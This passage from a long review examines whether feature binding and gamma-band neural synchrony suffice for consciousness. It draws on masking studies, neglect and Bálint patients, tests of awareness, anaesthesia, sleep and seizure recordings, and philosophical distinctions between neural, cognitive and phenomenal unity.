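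Banica and Schwarzkopf also summarize earlier work by Schwarzkopf's group. In one experiment, continuous flash suppression of the discs removed the illusory triangle, but a suppressed background still changed how bright two visible targets looked. In another, rapid flicker hid small elements arranged into a shape. The hidden shape helped people identify a visible shape only if both occupied the same positions, and it had no effect when the visible shape was smaller. The brain apparently registered the elements' positions without joining them into a shape it could recognize at another size.

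A positive result in these experiments would require more than unconscious binding. Banica and Schwarzkopf tested whether people saw a contour when they could not see the discs that cause it. The brain might join hidden discs in a way that neither produces a visible contour nor helps with the judgement. Their results are therefore strong evidence against hidden parts producing a conscious shape, but weaker evidence against the brain joining those parts at all.

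Simpler grouping may survive masking. Kimchi, Devyatko and Sabary (2018) discuss an experiment by Pedro Montoro and colleagues in which people seemed to group masked elements by proximity and similarity in brightness. Kimchi and colleagues suggest that consciousness may be essential for only some kinds of perceptual organization. *Seeing the invisible*, a review of work on binocular rivalry, proposes a difference of degree, in which the brain binds distributed features unconsciously for a time but the result is fragile. *Non-Conscious Processing of Motion Coherence Can Boost Conscious Access* supports a similar view of suppressed motion and faces, in which some binding of basic features seems to survive at reduced strength but recognition of whose face it is does not.

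### Brain damage and patterns that alternate too fast

Damage to the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain, can stop patients from noticing things even when the stimulus is strong. After damage to one lobe, patients with neglect ignore much of what lies on the side opposite the damage. Patients with extinction notice an object on that side when it appears alone but miss it when another object competes with it. In Bálint's syndrome, which follows damage to both lobes, patients usually see one object at a time and may be unable to say which colour belongs to which shape.

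*The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception* (2018) reviews evidence that such patients still bind features of form. They can join lines and angles into shapes, group neighbouring or similar elements, and complete a figure that lies partly in the affected area of the visual field, although they may be unaware of what is there. Patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex show some of these abilities too.

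In 1997, Jason Mattingley and colleagues reported that a patient's extinction was less severe when the discs on the two sides formed a Kanizsa figure. The patient's brain must have related the two sides before it determined what the patient would notice. But the patient then tended to notice both sides, so the grouping helped to produce awareness rather than occurring without it. Banica and Schwarzkopf make a related objection to studies of neglect, in which only some of the discs fall on the neglected side. The patient is aware of the other discs, so the contours form with some awareness of their context.

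Ewa Wojciulik and Nancy Kanwisher reported in 1998 that a patient with Bálint's syndrome could not reliably say which of two words was coloured. Yet when he named the colour, a conflicting colour word slowed him more if that word was the coloured one. His brain seems to have paired the colour with the right word even though he could not report the pairing. He was aware of the colour, but not of its combination with the word.

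People with healthy brains can also register pairings of features that they cannot report. If someone looks for several minutes at red vertical stripes alternating with green horizontal ones, white vertical stripes later look slightly greenish and white horizontal ones slightly pink. Swapping the colours reverses the effect, so it depends on the pairing and not on how much of each colour and orientation the person has seen. Edward Vul and Donald MacLeod reported in 2006 that the aftereffect still occurs when the patterns alternate so fast that viewers cannot tell which colour goes with which orientation.

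As in the example of the red square and the green circle, the two displays differ only in how their features are paired, and the visual system responds to that difference. But this could be because some neurons respond only to stripes of a particular colour and orientation. If those neurons adapt, the aftereffect follows without the brain needing to form any new link.

### Was the stimulus really unseen?

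All the experiments with hidden stimuli depend on showing that participants were unaware of the stimuli. Researchers still disagree about how to show this (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025, *New methods, old questions*). In a subjective test, participants report what they saw. In an objective test, they try to detect or identify the stimulus, guessing if necessary, and are considered unaware only if they do no better than chance.

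The choice between a subjective and an objective test of awareness can reverse a conclusion. Suppose someone says she saw nothing but guesses the orientation of a hidden patch correctly 60 percent of the time. Her guesses are evidence of unconscious perception under the subjective test, but under the objective test they show that she was partly aware of the patch, so any binding of its features was not unconscious.

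Each kind of test can misjudge awareness. Lin and Murray (2014) note that a choice between "seen" and "not seen" may miss partial awareness, because people who glimpsed something may still answer "not seen". An objective test may overestimate awareness, since unconscious processing might help people guess correctly. Researchers have usually treated the objective test as stricter. Jimenez and colleagues cite recent work in which the two tests gave similar results once researchers converted them to a common scale, and other work in which either test could be more sensitive.

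Experimenters often exclude people who do too well on the awareness test, which creates a statistical problem. In *Multisensory Integration in Complete Unawareness*, Faivre, Mudrik and colleagues (2014) tested whether people could unconsciously compare a written digit with a spoken one. Participants were presented with a pair of digits, either the same or different, and then a clearly presented pair of letters. They judged the letters faster when both pairs matched or both differed. The researchers excluded anyone who could judge the digits with more than 65 percent accuracy. This removed 9 of 26 people when only the written digit was hidden and 6 of 28 when only the spoken one was hidden.

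Chance scores vary, so a cutoff like this can let in people who have some awareness. Consider someone who can really judge 60 percent of the pairs correctly and has 96 trials. Her score has a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 96) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. A cutoff of 65 percent is one standard deviation above her true ability, so the experimenters would keep her about 84 percent of the time. A lower cutoff would exclude more people like her, but those it kept would include some who were aware and merely had an unlucky score.

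The problem is less serious for the experiment in which Faivre and colleagues hid both digits, because they excluded none of its 21 participants. If all 21 had a true accuracy of 60 percent, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that none would score above 65 percent. A few could still have been partly aware, and their responses might account for much of the average effect.

Lax criteria for unawareness have misled researchers before. According to Jimenez and colleagues, an influential 1983 study treated people as unaware if they scored below 60 percent, although chance was 50 percent, and a later study with stricter criteria failed to reproduce its findings. Some researchers now argue that psychologists should assume all perception is conscious until someone proves otherwise.

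More ambitious claims about unconscious integration have also been hard to replicate. Hirschhorn, Kahane and colleagues (2021) report in *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited* that a later experiment failed to reproduce an earlier finding that people integrate hidden sentences, or even two-word phrases. Other teams failed to confirm that people unconsciously detect when an object does not belong in a scene. These failures concern the meaning of words and scenes, so they do not directly contradict Keizer and colleagues' result with striped patches. However, they make it harder to accept any single positive result until other laboratories have repeated it.

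### Does the distance between features matter?

Some of the conflicting results might be correct if awareness is necessary only for certain kinds of integration. Mudrik, Faivre and Koch (2014), in *Information integration without awareness*, propose that the need for awareness depends on how far apart the things to be integrated are. (Koch also co-authored the 1990 theory.) They call the greatest distance over which the brain can join two things an integration window, which can be measured in space, time, number of senses or complexity of meaning. They propose that all these windows are smaller without awareness.

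They suggest a test with four tilted bars in a row. Three tilt by 45° one way, and one of the two in the middle tilts by 45° the other way. If the brain averages all four, the result is

(45° + 45° + 45° − 45°)/4 = 22.5°.

If the brain can average only the two in the middle, they cancel and the result is 0°. Looking at the bars should make a later stimulus appear tilted, and the amount of tilt should show which average the brain used. Mudrik and colleagues predict an average of 22.5° when people see the bars and 0° when they do not.

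The best evidence available in 2014 concerned integration over time. One experiment varied the visibility of moving stimuli and the time between the appearance of their parts. The brain integrated the parts over shorter intervals when people were unaware of the stimuli. Mudrik and colleagues admit that hiding a stimulus usually also weakens it, which might itself shorten the intervals.

Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed the studies published since 2013 and found mixed results on integration across space. People generally integrated hidden stimuli that fitted within 3 degrees of the visual field, about 3 centimetres on a screen 57 centimetres away. Beyond 4 degrees, some experiments found integration, in one case over 12.6 degrees, and others found none. The few studies that tested several distances usually found an effect at all of them or at none. Results for time were also inconsistent,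 but some studies reported integration over 1.3 and even 3.3 seconds.

Hirschhorn and colleagues suggest that the brain can integrate information over longer intervals when the meaning is simple. This is plausible, since one experiment found unconscious integration of two arrows over 96 milliseconds and another found none for two words over the same interval. But this dependence on simplicity makes the proposal harder to test. Unless researchers specify in advance how simple the meaning must be, they can explain almost any result by adjusting one integration window or another. In their review, Hirschhorn and colleagues also accepted each study's conclusions without assessing how reliable the effects were.

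*Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted* (Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog, 2024) reports that when people attend to a stream of moving lines, the brain combines small sideways offsets in different lines, even if they come up to 450 milliseconds apart. People cannot prevent this, and an unrelated object appearing during the stream does not interrupt it. But people are watching the stream the whole time, so the result is not a counterexample to Mudrik and colleagues' proposal, which is about the integration of things that people do not see. Mudrik and colleagues distinguish this from unconscious ways of integrating visible things.

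Distance in the visual field is different from distance in the brain, so small windows don't necessarily correspond to local synchrony, or large ones to synchrony between distant areas, which Singer thinks is what matters for consciousness. The colour and motion of a single dot are in the same place, so the spatial window is zero, yet the neurons that represent them may be in V4 and MT. Two small bars a few degrees apart may activate neurons in one area. An experiment could therefore find that awareness is unnecessary within 3 degrees without showing anything about how far neural signals have to travel.

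### What follows for synchrony

One sound case of unconscious binding is enough to refute the claim that binding suffices for awareness. The claim that synchrony suffices for awareness is harder to refute in this way, because the argument needs another premise:

1. The brain sometimes binds features without awareness.
2. In at least one of these cases, it binds them by synchrony.
3. Therefore, synchrony sometimes occurs without awareness.

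None of the experiments with hidden stimuli described above tested premise 2. Keizer and colleagues measured behaviour, as did Banica and Schwarzkopf and most of those who tested patients. Fahrenfort and colleagues recorded brain activity, but they tested whether a program could recognize a figure from the pattern of voltages, not whether any neurons fired in step. Melloni and colleagues measured synchrony while presenting unseen words, but did not show that it bound any features. If Roelfsema is right that the brain binds features by raising firing rates, premise 2 may never be true.

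However, someone who believes that all binding in the brain happens through synchrony can't appeal to this gap. On that view, premise 2 follows from premise 1, and any unconscious binding is also unconscious synchrony. Anyone who holds that synchrony suffices for awareness must therefore reject the evidence for unconscious binding or accept that some binding happens without synchrony.

Crick and Koch had already allowed this in 1990, when they separated inborn and learned binding from ad hoc binding and gave only the last to synchrony. The evidence for unconscious binding looks different when sorted in the same way:

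| Evidence | What was combined | What the person was unaware of | Could existing connections explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keizer and colleagues | Orientation and location | The patch | Yes, through neurons that respond to both |
| Vul and MacLeod | Colour and orientation | The pairing | Yes, through neurons that respond to both |
| Fahrenfort and colleagues | Parts of an illusory shape | The surface, on some trials | Probably, through connections that join contours |
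| Faivre and colleagues | A written and a spoken digit | Both digits | Partly, through reading and practice at the task |
| Wojciulik and Kanwisher | A colour and a word | The pairing | Less easily |

A defender of synchrony can accept every row but the last without giving up anything important. If existing connections did the binding in those cases, synchrony was not needed, and they do not show that ad hoc binding occurs without awareness. In the last row, colour and word were paired arbitrarily, so ad hoc binding is more likely. The defender could reply that the patient was aware of the colour, or that his brain had marked the coloured word by its position. The last row also describes only one patient, and nobody measured his neural synchrony.

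Mudrik and colleagues found further support for treating new combinations differently from familiar ones. Hidden chess positions affected the responses of expert players but not those of beginners. When people hear "ba" while watching lips say "ma", they often report hearing "na". When the experimenters hid the lips, people heard "ba", although the mismatch slowed their later responses. Faivre and colleagues likewise found that hidden digits had no effect on 22 people who had not first practised the task with digits they could see and hear. Mudrik and colleagues conclude that awareness may be necessary for forming a connection but not for using it later.

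There are exceptions. Hirschhorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which people formed associations between hidden words without conscious practice, and Mudrik and colleagues mention people who learned to associate tones with smells while asleep. But learning that two things go together is not the same as seeing them as features of one object, and experimenters cannot easily tell whether a sleeper was briefly aware of something and then forgot it.

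Even if ad hoc binding never occurred without awareness, it might not produce awareness. Mudrik and colleagues think that awareness instead makes new combinations possible. If they are right, ad hoc binding would be sufficient for awareness without causing it, as all binding is in Zeki and Bartels's theory.

The fast-alternating stripes come closest to testing synchrony itself. Red vertical stripes alternate with green horizontal ones, so the display has the same timing that the temporal binding hypothesis requires of neurons. If the neurons for each feature kept up with the display, those for red would fire in step with those for vertical and out of step with those for horizontal, yet the viewer would still not know which colour went with which orientation. Vul and MacLeod did not record from neurons, so this is only a possibility. A more decisive experiment would hide a red square and a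 green circle on some trials and a green square and a red circle on others, look for an effect that depended on the pairing, and record whether the neurons for each pair fired in step.

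## Can neurons synchronize without awareness?

Researchers can also look for synchrony in brains that are probably not conscious, which avoids having to hide a stimulus from someone who is awake. The oldest example may be the 1989 recordings from anaesthetised cats, in which synchrony between two sites in the visual cortex depended on whether one bar or two crossed the screen. If the cats were unconscious, synchrony occurred without awareness. If that synchrony was also binding the parts of the bar, the recordings were already evidence against the narrower claim that synchrony suffices for awareness when it binds features. If the cats were dimly conscious, the recordings don't count against either claim.

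Crick and Koch thought the essential features of consciousness were probably missing in slow-wave sleep (the deepest stage) and under deep anaesthesia, and present in a limited form in dreams. They called light anaesthesia "the really difficult case", because the brain might be partly conscious and many experiments on mammals used it. They also knew of no reliable test for whether a surgical patient was unconscious. One promising sign of consciousness was a 40 Hz wave in the brain's response to a sharp click, lasting four to six cycles, or 100 to 150 milliseconds. Some researchers claimed that it disappeared when anaesthetized people lost consciousness. If all gamma synchrony disappeared in the same way, the claim that synchrony suffices for awareness would have passed a hard test.

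### Retinas and brain slices

Neurons can synchronize outside the cortex and even outside the body. In *Synchronous oscillations in the cat retina*, Neuenschwander, Castelo-Branco and Singer (1999) recorded simultaneously from several retinal ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain. The cells oscillated in precise synchrony over large distances, and their spontaneous firing was also synchronized, at about 30 Hz. Singer and Neuenschwander had already reported retinal synchrony in 1996.

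Few people think a retina is aware of anything, but a retina is normally part of an animal. If the animal is awake, synchrony in its retina occurs together with awareness. Retinal synchrony is therefore a counterexample to the sufficiency claim only if it also occurs while the animal is unconscious. Because retinal cells can synchronize spontaneously, without a stimulus, their synchrony need not correspond to anything the animal perceives.

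Brain slices are a clearer case because the tissue is isolated from the animal. In *Cholinergic induction of network oscillations at 40 Hz in the hippocampus*, Fisahn and colleagues (1998) activated hippocampal slices through their receptors for acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The tissue began to oscillate at 40 Hz and could continue for hours, with the main neurons firing at particular phases of the rhythm. If 40 Hz synchrony by itself suffices for awareness, this tissue was aware for hours. Panpsychists such as Hunt and Schooler might accept some version of that conclusion, but most people would not.

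The slice is evidence only against the broad claim that synchrony alone suffices for consciousness. It doesn't represent colours or shapes, so its synchrony doesn't bind features, and it lacks the attention and working memory that Crick and Koch required. Grossberg had also held, for other reasons, that resonance in the hippocampus isn't conscious.

### Four measures

Evidence from whole brains is harder to interpret because researchers measure at least four different things and often call more than one of them synchrony.

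Gamma power, the strength of the gamma rhythm at a single electrode, depends partly on local synchrony. If *N* neurons each add a wave of height 1 to the signal and all the waves line up, the total has a height of *N* and a power of *N*². If their phases are random, most of the waves cancel and the power averages only *N*. A hundred synchronized neurons therefore produce a power of 10,000, the same as the average for 10,000 neurons firing at random phases, so high gamma power can mean either better synchrony or more activity.

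Amplitude correlation measures whether the gamma rhythms at two sites grow stronger and weaker together. Phase synchrony measures whether the rhythms' cycles line up at one moment (the order parameter *R*) or keep a constant phase difference over time (the phase-locking measure *P*). Spike synchrony, the subject of the temporal binding hypothesis, measures whether individual neurons fire together.

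The table below shows two invented recordings from a pair of sites, A and B, at four successive moments. Power is the average of the squared amplitudes.

| Recording | Amplitude at A | Amplitude at B | Phase difference | Power at each site | Amplitude correlation | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitudes match | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Phases match | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |

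Power is the same throughout, while amplitude correlation and phase synchrony take opposite values. Amplitude correlation can therefore rise even when phase synchrony is completely lost, and this seems to be roughly what happens under one common anaesthetic.

### Anaesthesia

Bola, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *Loss of consciousness is related to hyper-correlated gamma-band activity in anesthetized macaques*, looked for a sign of unconsciousness common to anaesthesia and sleep. They analysed recordings from the surface of the cortex in four macaques given ketamine, medetomidine or propofol. They also analysed recordings from electrodes inside the brains of ten epilepsy patients during wakefulness, non-REM sleep and REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. They calculated the correlation between gamma amplitudes for each pair of areas.

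In resting wakefulness, correlations between areas were intermediate. Under propofol and in non-REM sleep, positive correlations became stronger and more numerous. This increase was absent in REM sleep and limited under ketamine. Bola and colleagues suggest this is because people often have dreamlike experiences in both states, although they do not respond to the outside world. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity Resembles Cortical Architecture at Various Levels of Isoflurane Anesthesia* (2018) reports a similar pattern in six ferrets, whose amplitude correlations rose strongly as anaesthesia deepened.

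These results refute the simple idea that more gamma coupling means more awareness, but they reveal little about phase. *Altered dynamical integration/segregation balance during anesthesia-induced loss of consciousness* (2023) measured phase using 128 electrodes on the left hemisphere of one macaque, and found a change in the opposite direction. The researchers calculated *R* across all the electrodes for about eight minutes of rest and eight of anaesthesia. In the gamma range, it fell by 49.1 percent under propofol and 65.6 percent under ketamine. They then divided the electrodes into about 14 clusters. Synchrony within clusters of neighbouring electrodes did not change significantly. When they instead chose the electrodes in each cluster at random from across the hemisphere, gamma synchrony fell in all 100 random groupings under both drugs.

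*R* also falls if distant sites settle into constant but different phases, whereas *P* does not. Hwang, McNally and Choi (2013) used *P* in *Reduction in cortical gamma synchrony during depolarized state of slow wave activity*. Ten mice walked on a treadmill until an injection of ketamine and xylazine stopped them. Under these drugs the cortex produces slow waves, in which neurons alternate between an active ON state and a quiet OFF state. During the ON state, gamma power was as high as in waking mice, and higher in the motor cortex. But phase-locking between the motor cortex and the touch area of the cortex dropped, and began to return as the mice woke up. Just after the injection, while the mice were still walking, gamma power rose sharply as phase-locking fell.

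Phase-locking between the motor cortex and the part of the thalamus that serves it did not change significantly during anaesthesia, although it dropped elsewhere. This is compatible with Llinás's theory, because the theory also requires resonance with the nonspecific loops, and Hwang and colleagues did not record from those.

*Propofol-mediated loss of consciousness disrupts predictive routing and local field phase modulation* (Xiong, Donoghue and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) describes a modern counterpart to the click response that interested Crick and Koch. The researchers played sequences of five tones to two monkeys. Usually one tone repeated, but sometimes the last tone was different. A more complicated surprise came when the monkeys had got used to a different last tone and then heard five identical ones. According to MIT News' *The way sensory prediction changes under anesthesia*,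 a sensory area can detect an odd last tone by itself, but detecting the more complicated surprise requires areas nearer the front of the brain.

When the monkeys were awake, an odd last tone increased gamma activity in the sensory area and then in the frontal area. When they were unconscious, the increase in the sensory area was even larger, but the frontal neurons no longer increased their activity in turn. A computer program could no longer reliably detect either kind of surprise from the frontal neurons' activity, and several measures of communication between the areas declined.

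In Xiong and colleagues' model, slower rhythms between 8 and 30 Hz normally carry predictions back to the sensory areas and suppress their response to expected input. Propofol weakens those rhythms, so the sensory area responds too strongly. The larger gamma response is therefore not evidence of better binding. But the result still counts against treating strong local gamma activity as sufficient for awareness, and it agrees with what Melloni and colleagues found for unseen words.

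### Fast rhythms in slow-wave sleep

Most of the recordings from anaesthetized animals measured the combined activity of many neurons, but recordings during sleep have also measured single neurons. Le Van Quyen and colleagues (2016), in *High-frequency oscillations in human and monkey neocortex during the wake–sleep cycle*, recorded from people and monkeys with grids of closely spaced electrodes. One of them, Dehghani (2016), gives more detail in *Inhibitory Orchestration of Neocortical Beta and Gamma Oscillations Across the Wake–Sleep Cycle*. The grids were ten electrodes by ten, and the researchers could distinguish probable inhibitory neurons from probable excitatory ones by how they fired. The fast oscillations were 30 to 50 Hz in the human temporal cortex and 15 to 30 Hz in the monkeys' motor areas.

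While the subjects were awake, the oscillations at two electrodes were much less similar when the electrodes were farther apart. In slow-wave sleep, the oscillations were coherent over several millimetres. Inhibitory neurons fired in synchrony with one another and at consistent phases of the rhythm up to about 3 millimetres away. In the monkeys, this synchrony sometimes extended from one cortical area to the next. Over these distances, fast synchrony was greatest in the state in which people are least likely to be conscious.

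The oscillations often travelled across the cortex as waves, at around 500 millimetres per second. A 40 Hz wave at that speed is 12.5 millimetres long, so two sites 3 millimetres apart along its path would be 6 milliseconds, or 86°, out of phase. They would be perfectly coherent (*P* = 1) but only roughly in step (*R* ≈ 0.73). For this reason, the direct synchrony between inhibitory neurons is better evidence.

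In *Human Gamma Oscillations during Slow Wave Sleep*, Valderrama and colleagues (2012) recorded from 20 epilepsy patients with electrodes on the scalp and inside the skull. Gamma oscillations appeared in every region they examined, but coherence between sites fell off quickly with distance. Slow-wave sleep thus seems to combine strong synchrony over millimetres with little gamma synchrony between distant areas.

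Sleep might even provide evidence against the narrower claim. Le Van Quyen and colleagues suggest that the coherent oscillations reactivate patterns from waking life, which may help consolidate memories. If a sleeping brain reactivated the neurons for a red square and a green circle, with the right pairs in synchrony, it would be binding features without awareness. Nobody knows whether this happens. The recordings did not show what the neurons represented, and the synchrony was most pronounced in inhibitory cells, which are not the obvious cells to carry information about colour and shape.

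### Seizures

The evidence so far leaves open the possibility that synchrony between distant areas is sufficient for consciousness. Epileptic seizures are the most direct challenge to this idea. In *Impaired consciousness during temporal lobe seizures*, Arthuis, Valton and colleagues (2009) studied seizures, some of which leave the patient conscious, and found that loss of consciousness went with greater synchrony between the cortex and distant structures beneath it. If long-range synchrony were enough for awareness, patients should not have lost consciousness as it increased.

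The study measured nonlinear correlation, which reflects how well one signal can be predicted from another. Two signals dominated by the same slow discharge can have a high nonlinear correlation without any gamma synchrony. The finding therefore counts against the claim that long-range synchrony of any kind suffices for consciousness, but not clearly against the claim that long-range gamma synchrony does.

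These patients may lose consciousness for another reason. *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model* (2024) describes evidence that temporal lobe seizures reduce input from arousal systems beneath the cortex. Much of the cortex then produces slow waves at 1 to 2 Hz, as in deep sleep, while the fast seizure activity stays in the temporal lobe. If so, the excessive synchrony might accompany the loss of consciousness without causing it. That matters for explaining epilepsy, but synchrony does not suffice for consciousness if it persists without awareness, whatever caused the loss.

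Neurons can be highly active and synchronized while a person is unconscious, as happens in generalized convulsive seizures. *Distinct signatures of loss of consciousness* reports that when seizures spread to both sides of the brain and cause convulsions, the cortex becomes more active as consciousness is lost, and its neurons fire more, most consistently towards the back of the brain. Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi, in *Consciousness and Anesthesia* (2008), describe generalized convulsive seizures as strongly synchronized across a large part of the cortex and thalamus.

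### Were the subjects really unconscious?

A defender of synchrony might reply that some of these people and animals were aware. The objection is serious because experimenters usually infer unconsciousness from a lack of response. The macaque with 128 electrodes was considered anaesthetized once it stopped reacting to a touch on the paw or a cotton swab in the nose, and the mice were considered anaesthetized once they stopped walking.

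Alkire and colleagues give several reasons to distrust this inference. In the isolated forearm technique, a tourniquet keeps a paralysing drug out of one arm, so a patient under general anaesthesia can still move that hand. Some patients converse by hand signals and later deny having been awake. Anaesthetics can also block working memory, so a patient may fail to obey an instruction because she has forgotten it. At higher doses, ketamine leaves people with open eyes and a blank stare, possibly because it affects brain areas involved in deciding to act. People woken from slow-wave sleep early in the night often report nothing, but they sometimes report fragments of thought.

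The objection weakens the results for ketamine most. It weakens those for deep anaesthesia much less, since Alkire and colleagues argue that consciousness must vanish at some point before the brain's electrical activity goes flat, and it doesn't affect those for the hippocampal slice. It can also make the claim of sufficiency untestable, because no observation could count against the claim if the only reason to think a sleeping or convulsing patient is conscious is that her neurons are synchronized. As Chalmers argued, researchers need some independent way to decide who is conscious before they can look for the neural basis of consciousness.

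### Does only long-range synchrony count?

In his later theory, Singer holds that local synchrony is not enough for consciousness, so the findings from the slice, the millimetre-scale coherence in the sleeping brain and the monkeys' response to odd tones do not count against the theory. Much of the evidence from anaesthesia favours it. This includes the results in mice and the macaque, as well as a report by Alkire and colleagues that gamma coherence between the front and back of the brain declines gradually under anaesthesia, and that coherence declines much more over long distances than over short ones.

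These findings bear more directly on whether long-range gamma synchrony suffices for awareness than on whether awareness requires it. If it suffices, it should be missing whenever awareness is missing, and these researchers could check this. Testing whether it is necessary would require studying conscious subjects, including dreamers.

The check was only partly successful, because synchrony fell but did not disappear. In the macaque under propofol, about half the waking level remained. Anyone who holds that long-range gamma synchrony suffices for consciousness must therefore say that this was too little, and explain why the threshold is higher.

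The reply has to specify the frequency as well as the distance. Neuroscience News' *Brain Wave Phase Locking May Be Key to Unconsciousness* describes a study in which ketamine and another anaesthetic, dexmedetomidine, both increased phase-locking at low frequencies, particularly between the two hemispheres. Long-range phase synchrony therefore grew as consciousness was lost. The remaining claim is that sufficiently strong gamma phase synchrony between distant areas suffices for awareness. None of the recordings described here clearly refutes this claim, but it is much narrower than the idea that features become conscious when their neurons fire in step, since the neurons for "red" and "square" could do that within a few millimetres of each other.

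### Selective synchrony

Another way to deal with seizures is to say that synchrony must be selective. The temporal binding hypothesis has always required synchrony within objects and not between them, so this condition is not arbitrary. If a seizure synchronized all the neurons for "red", "square", "green" and "circle", every *R* in the earlier example would be 1, and the binding would be destroyed because the brain could no longer represent which colour went with which shape.

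Four groups of neurons can form synchronized sets in 15 ways, from all four together to all four apart. If each arrangement is equally likely, learning which one has occurred provides log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits of information. If a seizure always synchronizes all four, only one arrangement is possible and that information is lost. Alkire and colleagues make the same kind of argument about the whole brain. Under very deep anaesthesia, the cortex alternates between near silence and brief bursts of global activity, so it has two states and can convey at most one bit. They conclude that consciousness requires both integration, meaning that areas affect one another, and a large repertoire of possible activity patterns. *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface*, a review from October 2026, likewise reports that propofol reduces integration and reorganizes the network, and does not just lower correlation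 overall.

Seizures and brain slices are not counterexamples to the narrower claim, which requires selective synchrony, because neither synchronizes the features of an object. Bola and colleagues found intermediate correlations in waking brains, which are compatible with selective synchrony but do not demonstrate it. An average correlation of 0.5 could reflect selective synchrony, with half the pairs perfectly correlated and half independent, or nonselective synchrony, with every pair moderately correlated.

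But requiring synchrony to be selective does not rule out the anaesthetized cats, because their synchrony was already selective. A defender has to argue that the cats were partly conscious or that synchrony within one visual area is too local to count. Appealing to the size of the repertoire, as Alkire and colleagues do, raises another problem. If a brain is conscious because it can enter a great many different integrated states, synchrony is at most one way of producing such states, and something else could produce them too.

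### Necessary but not sufficient

Some defenders of synchrony have given up the claim that it suffices for consciousness. Sewards and Sewards argued in 2001 that synchronized oscillations are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, in response to reports that gamma oscillations are often larger under anaesthesia than without it. They also proposed, based on the rivalry experiment with cats, that the strength and synchrony of the oscillations determine how much awareness they produce.

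These two proposals are compatible only if we assume that synchrony affects awareness only when some further condition is met. If the strength of the oscillations always determined the degree of awareness, an anaesthetized animal with larger oscillations would be more aware than a waking one. The further condition might be working arousal systems or communication with the front of the brain. This view is reasonable, but it means that a brain could have all the synchrony it needs for awareness and still be unaware.

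The claim that synchrony is both necessary and sufficient for awareness also needs evidence that awareness never occurs without synchrony, and dreams make that doubtful for synchrony between distant areas. *Power and Coherence in the EEG of the Rat* (2020) reports that coherence between cortical areas at high gamma frequencies is lower in REM sleep than in waking. However, rats can't report their dreams, and the coherence is reduced rather than absent. The macaque gives a stronger reason for doubt. Its overall gamma synchrony fell to about 51 percent of the waking level under propofol and about 34 percent under ketamine. Suppose that it was unconscious under propofol but having dreamlike experiences under ketamine, as Bola and colleagues' interpretation of the two drugs would suggest. The level of synchrony sufficient for awareness would then have to be above 51 percent and the level necessary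 for it no higher than 34 percent, so no single threshold could be both necessary and sufficient.

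## Would explaining how an object is bound explain why it is experienced?

Suppose better experiments settled all these disputes by showing that gamma synchrony between distant brain areas occurs whenever a brain is conscious and at no other time. Results about anaesthetics, seizures or hidden stimuli would still not explain why neurons that fire in step should produce an experience. This question is easy to overlook because researchers use the word "binding" for several different things.

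### Neurons, information and experience

Revonsuo (1999), in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, distinguishes three levels at which a brain might join things together. At the neural level, separate neurons form a group that acts as a unit. At the cognitive level, the results of separate processes form one representation, which the brain can use for recognition and memory. At the phenomenal level, features come together in what a person experiences. For a red square, the "red" and "square" neurons fire in step, the brain can use the information that the red thing is square, and the person sees a red square.

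"Bound" can describe experience, information or neurons, so an argument can easily slip from one level to another. Someone might start from the fact that we see a red square as one thing, infer that the brain must bind red to square, add that neurons bind by firing in step, and conclude that synchrony explains why we see one thing. These steps move from experience to information to neurons, and the conclusion returns to experience, but no step explains how a group of neurons, or a piece of combined information, comes to be an experience.

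Revonsuo finds the same confusion in a published disagreement. Crick and Koch defined the binding problem as how neurons in many visual areas temporarily become active as a unit. The philosopher John Searle objected that this was only one possible approach to it. Revonsuo thinks Searle meant the unity of experience, whereas Crick and Koch meant the unity of a group of neurons. Synchrony might completely solve Crick and Koch's problem without addressing Searle's at all.

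Revonsuo also distinguishes binding that recovers the unity of an outside object from binding that produces the unity of an experienced one. Dreamers see whole objects that are not there, and people who fuse a random-dot stereogram see a solid shape in a scatter of dots. As an example of the first kind of binding without the second, he cites neurons that synchronize in response to objects in anaesthetized animals, which he takes to be totally unconscious. Crick and Koch were less sure that animals under light anaesthesia are unconscious, so the evidence for binding without experience is weaker.

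In *The Quilt of Consciousness* (2010), the philosopher Tim Bayne objects that the case for synchrony is circular. Synchrony could connect binding with consciousness if there were separate evidence that it was involved in each. Bayne knows of no such evidence for consciousness, and thinks people give synchrony a role in consciousness only because they already assume that binding has one. His objection is too harsh, since Melloni and colleagues had already linked long-range phase-locking with seeing a word, though not with binding its features.

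### One object and one experience

Unity at the phenomenal level also comes in several kinds. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, point out that object unity depends on how things seem to the person. Someone who hallucinates a red book can experience object unity, because the colour and shape seem to belong to one thing. If someone sees a car in front of her but hears its engine as though it were behind her, her experience of the car lacks object unity, even though the car is real.

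Experiences of different objects can still belong together. A person sees a car and a tree in the same space, with one to the left of the other. This spatial unity doesn't cover everything, because a mood or a thought about philosophy may have no location. Two experiences have a broader kind of unity, phenomenal unity, if there is something it is like to have them both together. In *The Phenomenal Field*, another chapter of his book, Bayne gives the example of hearing a rumba on a bar's stereo while watching the bartender mix a mojito. The rumba is not a feature of the drink, but the hearing and the seeing are parts of one overall experience.

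Bayne and Chalmers divide the binding problem much as Revonsuo does. One problem, which they call a sort of engineering problem, is how the brain brings together information about red and square so that the person can report a red square, reason about it and act on it. The other is why the person experiences the red and the square as one object. Someone could solve the first problem without solving the second.

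They use an experiment by George Sperling to argue that having information available together is different from experiencing it together. Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second. A tone then indicated which row to report, and whichever row it was, they named an average of 3.3 of its four letters. Since they did not know in advance which row they would need, about 3 × 3.3 = 9.9 letters must have been available just before the tone. But when they had to report all twelve letters, they named only 4.5. The natural reading is that people could use the contents of any one row but not of all three together.

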